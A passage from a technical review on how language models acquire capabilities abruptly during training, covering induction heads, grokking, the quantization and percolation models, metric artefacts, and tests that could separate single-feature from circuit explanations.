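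The philosophers Fodor and Lepore objected long ago that this gives no way to compare meanings across two spaces. Two words might be close in one and far apart in the other. Grindrod and his co-authors reply that a word has a similar meaning in two spaces to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. The spaces can have different dimensions, or even different numbers of dimensions, because the comparison depends on the network of relations they represent.

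Sparse autoencoders challenge the holist view that a vector's meaning comes from its neighbours. If the vector for "king" is a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", its meaning might come from those features instead. Grindrod argues that holism survives provided that the features are countable. If countability requires a definite number of features, feature splitting is a problem, because the number found depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

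His argument concerns the meaning of words and doesn't settle where a capability resides. A feature could get its meaning from its relations to other features and still, on its own, be what a model needs to start refusing requests. But his reply to Fodor and Lepore suggests how to compare circuits that have no parts in common. Researchers have found the route from a city through its state to the capital using transcoder features, directions for words, or, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, small sets of neurons. They can reasonably call these the same mechanism if the intermediate steps stand in the same relations. For a capability, those relations have to be causal, not just nearness in a space. In each of these cases, changing the represented state changed the model's answer.

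## What each view predicts about sudden jumps in capability

Nearly all the experiments so far used fully trained models. They can show which parts of a model a capability uses, but not which of those parts formed last. Researchers might learn this from a capability jump, which is a sharp rise in performance over a short stretch of training or a small increase in model size. If a model fails a task at one checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and does well at the next, researchers can compare the two and look for what the first one lacked.

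Wei and colleagues drew attention to such jumps in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they define an ability as emergent if models perform at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. Their examples include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. The definition covers how performance changes with scale but not why, and the single-feature view and the circuit view predict different causes.

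### If a single feature is missing

On the single-feature view, the rest of the network provides general-purpose support, so a sudden jump in a capability happens when the model learns the feature behind it. Adding only that feature to an earlier checkpoint should therefore produce the capability.

How researchers supply the feature to the earlier checkpoint matters. Setting it to the same value for every question won't work for a task like addition, so they could copy its activation from the later checkpoint separately for each question. But that activation may already contain the result of earlier steps, like the saved value of the "Prize" neuron. A fairer test would supply only the feature's input and output weights. If the earlier checkpoint could then answer new questions, the feature was all it lacked.

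Even a single feature can arrive suddenly. Suppose a feature reads from the residual stream with weight $a$ and writes to it with weight $b$, so that its effect is $u=ab$, and suppose the ideal effect is 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the two start out equal,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(1-u).$$

If $u$ starts at 0.001, the effect takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10 per cent of its final size and another 2.2 to reach 90 per cent. If $u$ starts at a millionth, the effect takes 5.8 units to reach 10 per cent, but still only another 2.2 to reach 90 per cent. A small starting value can therefore make the plateau very long without changing how long the rise takes. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a model of this type, in which each skill is learned along an S-shaped curve.

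A sudden jump is therefore not evidence against the single-feature view. But the suddenness comes from multiplying two weights, so this feature is already a small circuit with two connections.

### If several parts have to work together

On the circuit view, the parts of a circuit may form gradually and at different times, and performance rises when the last needed part or connection starts working. If a task needs four parts, and each independently works on a share $q$ of the questions, the model succeeds on $q^4$ of the questions. Likewise, if a ten-token answer counts as right only when every token is right, and each token is independently right with probability $q$, the success rate is $q^{10}$.

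| Success rate of each part or token | Four parts must all work | Ten tokens must all be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

In both columns, steady improvement in the parts barely raises the overall score at first, then raises it sharply. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether a jump comes from a completed circuit or from harsh scoring. The calculation also assumes that the four parts fail independently. If they all tend to fail on the same questions, the success rate at $q=0.5$ could be as high as 50 per cent.

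The parts need not improve together. Suppose three of them already work on 90 per cent of questions, and the fourth improves from 10 to 90 per cent. The model's success rate then rises from 7 to 66 per cent. The whole jump coincides with the improvement in one part, and a researcher who supplied that part just before the jump would get the full effect, as the single-feature view predicts.

The views disagree about what would happen at an earlier checkpoint. On the circuit view, if the other three parts worked on only half the questions, supplying the same part would raise the success rate from 1 to 11 per cent. On the single-feature view, the feature should help about as much at the earlier checkpoint as at the later one. To tell the views apart, researchers have to add a candidate feature at several points before the jump, including some well before it.

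The last thing a model needs for a capability may also be a connection between features. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Hoffmann and colleagues that when a capability depends on specialised components interacting, performance is likely to jump once the model learns the right interaction. Every feature could then be present before the jump, and adding more of any of them might have no effect.

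### A small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed a jump of this kind in diffusion models, which generate images. They trained small models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations, and the researchers then asked the models to generate the other four.

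Three classifiers estimated the probability that each picture had the requested shape, colour and size, and the score was the product of these probabilities. Around the 20th pass through the data, the models began to produce blue shapes that were one attribute change away from a training example. The small blue triangle was two changes away, and the models suddenly began to produce it around the 40th pass. When Okawa and colleagues added the three probabilities instead of multiplying them, the score rose smoothly over the same training.

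Multiplying the scores creates some of the suddenness. The choice is reasonable, since a small red triangle isn't what the researchers asked for, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of composition from the effect of scoring. The individual scores are more informative. The model produced rough shapes and sizes early, but its pictures were strongly biased towards red, the most common colour in the data, until late in training, so colour alone delayed the whole combination.

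Okawa and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. If a capability needs $n$ separate abilities, and the network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one at every step, the probability that it has all of them by step $t$ is

$$P(t)=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n .$$

They describe the curve as sharper for larger $n$, but this depends on whether training is plotted on a linear or logarithmic scale. With $p=0.1$, the probability passes 10 per cent at step 1 and 90 per cent at step 22 if the capability needs only one ability. With four abilities it does so at steps 8 and 35, and with twenty at steps 22 and 50. Needing more abilities greatly delays the rise but doesn't shorten it. The rise is sharper only in relative terms, because reaching 90 per cent takes 22 times as many steps as reaching 10 per cent with one ability, but only a little over twice as many with twenty. Researchers usually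 plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, which shows this ratio as distance and so makes the curve look steeper for larger $n$.

The formula's smooth curve shows the share of training runs in which the model has the capability. In any one run, the capability is absent until the model acquires the last ability it needs, and present from then on. However, the abilities don't have to be all-or-nothing for composition to matter. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a demonstration that skills which each improve smoothly with scale can multiply into a capability that seems to emerge suddenly.

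### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Average prediction loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, which seems hard to reconcile with sudden changes inside them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how the two could fit together. They propose that models learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. Suppose the $k$-th quantum helps with a share $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of predictions and lowers the loss on those from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

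$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. With $\alpha=0.4$, learning ten times as many quanta removes 60 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss. The thousandth quantum helps with about one prediction in 50,000, so its sudden arrival would be invisible in the average.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

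The pattern was less clear in real language models. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in the Pythia family of open models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters by their count. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it dropped at several. The researchers call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics, because they assume that one quantum is responsible for the first and several for the second.

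"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens whose losses depended on the weights in similar ways. Some groups showed a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it.

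The quanta model is compatible with both views of where capabilities reside. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm, so it could be a single feature or a whole circuit. When several quanta contribute to one prediction, they assume that each lowers the loss a little, so performance improves in small steps unless the language model happens to learn the quanta close together. In Okawa and colleagues' account, the contributions of the parts multiply instead, so performance stays low until the language model has learned the last part.

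Language models may combine the two patterns. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found all add to the score of the right answer, but the model gives that answer only if its score is the highest. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly as the sum grows slowly, even though no individual heuristic is essential.

The assumption that quanta are independent may also be wrong. Michaud and colleagues suggest that some may depend on others, which would change the order in which a model learns them. They also assume that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is useful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the resulting theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. Its alternative, the Domino model, predicts that loss falls at the same rate with training time as with model size, as if each new skill took about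 as long to learn as the last. Published measurements seem to fit this prediction somewhat better, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes them.

### Links that join into a network

Lubana and colleagues explain sudden jumps without assuming that any particular part forms last. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects went from nearly zero to perfect. Shortly afterwards, it improved suddenly at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and building a sentence around given words.

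The model learned which descriptions suit which nouns later and more gradually. To explain this, the researchers used percolation theory, which physicists use to study when scattered links join into one large network. Suppose the training text mentions that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. It never describes a lawyer as stoic, but a chain of links leads from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", so the model could infer that the description is allowed. No chain leads from "lawyer" to "rings", which the text uses only for telephones.

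If links appear at random between $E$ nouns and $K$ properties, a large connected network forms once the share of possible links passes about

$$p_c\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}} .$$

One class of words in the experiment had 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is about 402 links, or 0.25 per cent of those pairs. Below the threshold, the links form small, separate clusters. As more links are added beyond it, the largest cluster quickly absorbs the others.

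The theory predicts that, with the number of nouns fixed, the training time before the transition should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. Accuracy at matching nouns with descriptions followed this rule. It reached 30 to 35 per cent, above the 20 per cent maximum that Lubana and colleagues calculate for a model that only memorised pairs.

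Unscrambling was an exception to the rule. The time before the model could unscramble sentences with descriptions grew with the 3/2 power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties took eight times as long. With twice as many nouns, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation, but they suspect that the model has to learn a circuit for unscrambling on top of the grammar and the word rules.

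The links in this theory are facts in the training text, so the theory predicts when a jump will come but not which parts of the model change. If the model's own parts joined up in the same way, both the single-feature view and the simple version of the circuit view would be wrong about the jump. Any of hundreds of links between them could complete the network, and adding or removing one would usually make little difference. A researcher looking for the crucial last part would find a different one each time, or none.

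### Whether the metric creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps are artefacts of scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. They replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. They also chose metrics that produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models.

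The ten-token answer illustrates their argument. As accuracy per token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. The natural logarithm of that share rises steadily from −2.2 to −0.5, because taking logarithms turns the product of ten probabilities into a sum. But the same is true of a circuit with four parts that each succeed with probability $q$, if their success rates multiply, since $\log q^4=4\log q$. Harsh scoring and some circuits would therefore both produce a smooth logarithmic curve, so such a curve isn't evidence that the model lacks a circuit.

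Critics have also objected to the choice of continuous metrics. One such metric, token edit distance, averages the error over the digits of an answer. Lubana and colleagues point out that for 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. Scores on a metric that ignores what the digits mean can improve smoothly even if the model isn't getting better at addition.

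*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which tasks in the BIG-Bench collection showed emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total gain by the median step from one model to the next. The survey gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. This is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues set, even though the last step, from 20 to 90 per cent, looks like a jump.

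More importantly, some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. With four options, it is 0.75 for even guessing and 0 for complete confidence in the right answer. All three measures began to improve when the loss in pre-training, the main stage of training on text, fell below a certain level.

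Kendiukhov (2025) argues from such results in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that pre-training loss predicts capabilities better than the number of parameters. Performance on multiple-choice questions may also depend on skills whose effects multiply but which the test doesn't measure separately. To do better than chance, a model has to know the answer and connect it to the right letter. Until it can do both, the probability it gives the correct letter may stay near 25 per cent, even though that measure is continuous.

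Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found sudden drops in prediction loss itself. They trained small transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a graph, and measured the loss only on the answer. As they increased training compute, the loss on six of the tasks barely improved over a wide range and then fell rapidly. On four of those six, it was almost constant before dropping close to zero. They saw similar transitions when they fixed the model size and when they followed individual training runs.

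In one task, the model had to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Training showed no clear slow and fast phases with lists of eight numbers, but they appeared as the lists got longer. A longer list may require more steps to work together, which would support the circuit view, although a single feature could also take longer to learn when the task is harder. Training on one artificial task is very different from training a general language model, so these results show that jumps can be real but not how common they are.

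Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. If a jump still appears under a continuous metric, it isn't just an effect of scoring. Before the jump, the model may have lacked a feature, a complete circuit or a trigger.

### Differences between training runs

A jump across model sizes may also be partly luck, because developers seldom train each size more than once. Suppose that at each of five sizes, a model has an even chance of learning some task. In four of the 32 possible patterns, the model fails up to some size and succeeds at every larger one, so one run at each size would produce an apparent jump one time in eight. A hundred such tasks would produce about a dozen jumps on average, even though size made no difference to any of them.

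Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp drops in loss on monogenic tokens in their data could be noise, and they say that training several models of each size from different random seeds would test this better. Runs at one size could average 50 per cent on a set of questions in two ways. If half the runs solve nearly every question and half solve almost none, what the models learn is probably discrete. If every run solves about half the questions, learning is probably gradual.

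Evidence from training runs with different random seeds suggests that jumps happen at fairly consistent times. Barez and colleagues cite two studies of this. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on a million tokens through five training runs and found that sudden changes on individual tokens recurred at consistent points. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages in different runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

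This consistency counts against a literal reading of the formula from Okawa and colleagues. With four abilities and $p=0.1$, the formula implies that the middle 80 per cent of runs would acquire the capability anywhere between steps 8 and 35. In real training, the timing probably depends largely on how often the data require each ability, as Michaud and colleagues assume. But similar timing alone doesn't favour either view, because a single frequently useful feature or a set of frequently useful parts could be learned at about the same step in every run. Comparing what each run lacked just before its jump would be more revealing, because on the circuit view different runs might lack different parts.

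### A mechanism that lacks only its trigger

A third possibility is that the model may already have a complete mechanism for a task, but nothing that starts it under ordinary conditions. Performance then jumps when something triggers the mechanism. He et al. produced such a jump on word problems by steering a single feature in an already trained model.

Just before such a jump, supplying the missing feature would work perfectly, as the single-feature view predicts. Three further experiments could distinguish the two views. The first is to try other triggers, such as a different prompt. If these work too, the feature was only one way to activate a mechanism that already existed. The second is to remove other parts of the model while the trigger is on. If that destroys this capability but leaves most others intact, the model has a dedicated mechanism besides the trigger. The third is to supply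 the trigger at much earlier checkpoints, where the circuit view predicts it will fail because the mechanism is incomplete.

The closest evidence from models that don't yet show a capability comes from fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, using only small models, they could predict whether a capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

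Fine-tuning may have supplied a trigger, but it may also have built missing parts. If only a trigger were missing, a few examples should be enough and more should add little. If the effect keeps growing with more data, that would suggest fine-tuning is also building or strengthening some of the mechanism. A part can also be present but too weak, as in the mid-sized Qwen models, where the features for a planned noun were often not active enough.

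### Tests that could separate the explanations

The tests in the table apply to a jump that survives a continuous metric and recurs in several training runs. Most of them are weak on their own. For example, removing a feature after the jump may destroy the capability under any of the three explanations, so researchers also need to remove other candidate parts one at a time. Barez and colleagues report that feature directions keep drifting for some time after their meaning is established, so adding a feature from a later checkpoint to an earlier one may fail simply because the feature points the wrong way.

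| Test | Only one feature was missing | The last of several parts was missing | Only the trigger was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is absent just before the jump | The feature, and nothing else specific to the task | One part or connection, while the others already exist | The trigger, while the mechanism works if something else starts it |
| Adding one feature before the jump | Produces the capability, even at much earlier checkpoints | Produces it only when all the other parts are ready | Produces it once the mechanism is complete, as other triggers do |
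| Removing one feature after the jump | Only this feature's removal destroys this capability and spares others | Removing any needed part destroys it, unless a backup takes over | Removing the trigger stops the mechanism from starting, but another trigger restores it |
| Timing of internal change | The feature and performance rise together | Most parts form before performance rises | The mechanism forms early, and the trigger arrives at the jump |
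| Variation across random seeds | The same feature arrives at the jump in every run | Different parts may come last in different runs | Jumps may come at different times, but supplying a trigger removes most of the difference |

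## What changes inside a model when a capability appears during training

These tests require checkpoints from throughout training or, better still, a model whose training researchers can alter along the way. Researchers have followed the induction head more closely than any other mechanism. It lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, and its formation is the best-known internal change to coincide with a capability jump.

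### Two heads that continue a pattern

In the sequence A B C A B, a reader who expects the pattern to repeat will guess that C comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers make the same prediction. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at C also records that B came just before. The second, an induction head, acts at the final B. It attends to the earlier position whose vector records a preceding B, which is C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

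The rule works whatever A, B and C are. To find induction heads, the researchers therefore use a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that memorised phrases can't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and if its output raises that token's logit.

Later tokens in a text are easier to predict because more text comes before them, and Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning. They measure it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. According to Kendiukhov, Olsson's team studied 34 models, and every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. Before the change, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats below, whatever the model's size.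 This means that the models typically gave the correct 500th token less than 1.2 times the probability they gave the correct 50th token before the change, and about 1.5 times afterwards.

The capability and its mechanism, induction heads, both appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Other things could have changed in that window too, so the researchers also intervened on the formation of the heads.

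Barez and colleagues describe this intervention, called the "smeared key". It mixes information about the previous token into the keys that attention heads compare with their queries, a step the first head normally performs. One-layer models normally don't develop this kind of in-context learning, because the two heads have to be in different layers. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop it, and the jump came earlier in deeper models.

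This is close to the test of adding a missing part before the jump. If previous-token information had long been available and only the induction head was missing, supplying that information should have made little difference to the timing. The jump came earlier, so a lack of this information had probably been delaying it, as expected on the circuit view. The result isn't decisive, since smeared keys give every attention head access to the previous token and may have helped in other ways.

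Olsson and colleagues present evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They rate this evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but it is only correlational for large models.

### Holding part of a network fixed while the rest learns

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) analysed such a jump in a much smaller network with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. The network sees two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two, whose label it has to give. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

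With five possible labels, guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in its input, which gives 50 per cent, and then stopped improving for a while. Accuracy then rose sharply to 99.99 per cent. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels that were not in its training data, so it had learned a general method.

The researchers followed the induction heads by subtracting each head's attention to the wrong label from its attention to the right one. This difference is a simple progress measure, a quantity computed from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. It rose at the same time as accuracy, so by this measure too, the induction heads formed as the capability appeared.

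Looking at checkpoints in this way can show only that two things changed together. Singh and colleagues therefore used a method they call clamping, in which they held certain activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learned. For example, if one step of the mechanism works from the start, researchers can see how the other steps develop when the network doesn't have to learn that step first.

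The researchers used this method to identify three sub-circuits that each develop smoothly, and they suggest that the interaction between these sub-circuits causes the sudden drop in loss. One of the three copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy and had concentrated on how the network finds the right label to attend to. Varying the training data also changed when the drop occurred, and the researchers could explain these changes better by considering how the data affected each sub-circuit.

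This is good evidence that an abrupt gain can come from gradual changes in several parts. It also shows how a progress measure can miss those changes. A head's attention to the right label depends on all the steps that find that label, so the attention may stay low until those steps work together.

### Many heads, any of which will do

The trained network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them behaved to some extent like induction heads. Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. When they kept Head 3 and removed the other seven, accuracy was still about 98 per cent. No single head was necessary by the usual test, even though Head 3 was nearly sufficient by itself.

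They also trained networks in which only one second-layer head was active from the start. Each of the eight heads eventually learned the task, but the jump came later than in the full network and at a different time for each head. Extra heads apparently speed up learning but aren't needed to learn the task.

Barez and colleagues summarise this study as showing that the heads' contributions are largely additive and that the sharp transition comes from their total effect. I think this leaves out half of the explanation. The steps within each route to the answer also depend on one another, and Singh and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to that dependence.

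The network could have learned the task without Head 3, which would probably seem the most likely single component behind the jump because it became an induction head first and ended up strongest. The eight single-head networks share an arrangement of three roles: recording the previous token, matching it and copying the label. Even the first role isn't tied to a single head, because three first-layer heads attend to the previous token and each can support one or more of the strongest induction heads.

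### A calculation that forms out of sight

A different kind of jump, called grokking, shows more clearly how a mechanism can develop before performance improves. Power and colleagues, who named it in 2022, found that small networks trained on modular arithmetic reached high accuracy on their training questions early, while accuracy on new questions stayed near chance. After much more training on the same questions, accuracy on the new ones rose sharply.

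Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 8 makes 5. According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a network that had grokked this task uses trigonometric identities to do it.

Let the clock have $P$ numbers. Like GPT-J, the network represents a number $a$ by its position on several dials. On the dial that makes $k$ full turns every $P$ numbers, the position is the angle $\omega_k a$, with $\omega_k=2\pi k/P$. The network combines the positions of the two inputs using the identity for $\cos(x+y)$ that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in GPT-J, and the matching one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by

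$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\omega_k(a+b-c),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight it gives to each dial. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The formula takes care of going past twelve automatically, because a full turn brings a dial back to the same place.

Using more than one dial widens the gap between the right answer's score and the other scores. For 9 plus 8 on the twelve-hour clock, a dial with $k=1$ gives the right answer, 5, a score of 1, and gives 4 and 6 a score of 0.87 each. Adding a dial with $k=5$ raises the score of 5 to 2 and lowers the scores of 4 and 6 to 0. The next-highest scores are now 1, for 3 and 7, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

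Once researchers know the finished algorithm, they can look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They can keep only the waves in the network's output scores at the frequencies the final network uses, then test how well the network answers new questions with only those waves. Or they can remove only those waves and measure how much performance suffers. Nanda and colleagues used measurements like these, called progress measures, to show that the general circuit grew gradually during the long plateau, while accuracy on new questions was still poor.

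A calculation shows why accuracy can lag behind. Suppose that on a new question, memorisation favours a wrong answer by 5 logits and the general circuit favours the right one by $g$. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is $1/(1+e^{5-g})$.

| Lead from the general circuit | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 8 | 95% |

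The circuit grows steadily, but most of the gain in performance comes while $g$ is between 4 and 6. In the real network, the parts that had memorised answers also disappeared towards the end of the process, which would make performance rise more sharply.

Just before the jump, the network already contains the whole mechanism, but the mechanism is too weak to outweigh the memorised answers. This fits neither of the simple predictions, that the model lacks a feature or that it lacks a connection. It is closer to the circuit view, because the identity for $\cos(x+y)$ multiplies a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other, and neither quantity is useful alone.

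In 2023 Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a general one under weight decay. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, so it favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same result. From this they predicted, and then observed, two new effects. They called them ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general method returns to memorising, and semi-grokking, in which a network generalises only partly.

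It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments use small datasets, many passes over the same data and different weight decay, and that nobody has shown that their quantitative conclusions hold for large-scale pre-training.

### Algebra with symbols that change meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Algebra* that a small change to the task can produce quite different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on sequences of equations such as "dc = c". Each letter stands for an element of a group, a set with an operation that follows certain rules, like the numbers on a clock under addition. But the letters' meanings change from one sequence to the next. Giving each letter a fixed position on a dial is therefore useless, because "d" may act as zero in one sequence and as seven in another.

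In sequences of 200 equations, the model can answer about 90 per cent of the final questions by copying, because they have already appeared, either as written or with the two letters swapped. The researchers therefore tested it separately on questions that had not appeared in either form. Its accuracy on these was low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect.

The model had learned rules instead of trigonometry. One rule uses the identity element, which acts like zero in addition. The model can infer from "dc = c" that d is the identity, so "dp" equals p. Another rule eliminates wrong answers. If "xb = g", then g can't be the answer to "xy", because combining x with two different elements never gives the same result. On tests designed to isolate each rule, with 50 equations in the sequence, the model scored 99 per cent for the identity rule and 97 per cent for elimination.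 It scored only 60 per cent when it had to chain several equations together.

The accuracy curve for arithmetic therefore combines several mechanisms, which may form at different times. A researcher who tracked the trigonometric circuit from the grokking studies would see nothing develop in this model, even as it became very good at arithmetic, because a progress measure is useful only for the mechanism it was built around.

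Of the model's functions, copying comes closest to having a single location. The researchers took each attention head's output from sequences where the answer could be copied and inserted it into sequences where it couldn't. One head raised the probability of the target answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. However, the inserted output contains the result of the search for the right equation, so the experiment doesn't show that this head did the search. When the researchers planted a false equation in the sequence, the head promoted the false answer as well as the true one; whether it copies the right answer depends on where it attends.

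### Grammar and facts

There is less evidence from language models that internal changes precede new capabilities, but Barez and colleagues cite two studies. In 2024, Chen and colleagues followed a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Attention heads that link grammatically related words appeared during a sharp drop in the training loss, and the model improved on a test of grammar only afterwards. In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues studied how models learn facts. They found that performance plateaued while circuits formed in which attention retrieves the relevant information, and then improved rapidly.

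Chen and colleagues also suppressed the grammatical attention pattern during training, which delayed the improvement in grammar. This is evidence that the pattern contributes to the improvement and doesn't just precede it. But suppressing the pattern may have slowed learning in general, and suppressing another attention pattern of similar size would be a good control for this.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed one grammatical ability in ordinary language models. They used 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For each of 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, they trained a probe at every layer of every checkpoint to find the directions in the residual stream that predict the property.

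They then measured how much the model's prediction loss depends on those directions. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity, and $U$ contains the probe's directions, the share of the squared gradient that lies along them is

$$\pi=\frac{\sum\lVert U^{\top}g\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

A probe can also succeed by memorising a label for each word. To allow for this, the researchers compared the real probe with a control probe trained on random labels. When both probes use the same number of directions, the resulting measure, Concept Energy, is $\log_2(\pi_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{control}})$, where $\pi$ is the share of the squared gradient that a probe's directions capture. If that share is 0.8 per cent for the real probe and 0.2 per cent for the control, Concept Energy is 2.

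For subject-verb agreement in the smaller model, the probe improved fastest around step 297 of training, and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357. The model's own accuracy on grammatical sentence pairs improved fastest around step 1,414, about two checkpoints after these internal signals.

The lead may be shorter than it looks, and the ability to track the subject may have become readable only shortly before the model used it, or at about the same time. A baseline that used only the last word before the verb predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural 84.7 per cent of the time. The probe beat this baseline only after roughly 1,000 steps, when it reached 93 per cent. Before then it may have been relying largely on the last word, although the comparison with the control should remove some of this effect. The figure of 1,414 steps is also only the midpoint, on a logarithmic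 scale, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

The order also depends on how one dates a change. The next table gives the number of the 12 properties for which Concept Energy came before, at about the same time as, or after the probe's fastest improvement.

| Date used for Concept Energy | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 earlier, 1 same, 0 later | 9 earlier, 2 same, 1 later |
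| Highest peak | 8 earlier, 2 same, 2 later | 7 earlier, 3 same, 2 later |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 earlier, 5 same, 3 later | 4 earlier, 5 same, 3 later |

Choosing the first peak is reasonable because the question is when the model first starts to learn something. But about 45 per cent of the curves have more than one peak, and the first of several tends to come early whether or not it marks the start of learning. Wang and colleagues also stress that their measure doesn't show whether the model uses a concept.

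### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works poorly on another, because training changes the directions in which the model stores things. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on 32 checkpoints at once. For an input $x$ and checkpoint $\theta$, with activity $a^\theta(x)$, it computes

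$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}} .$$

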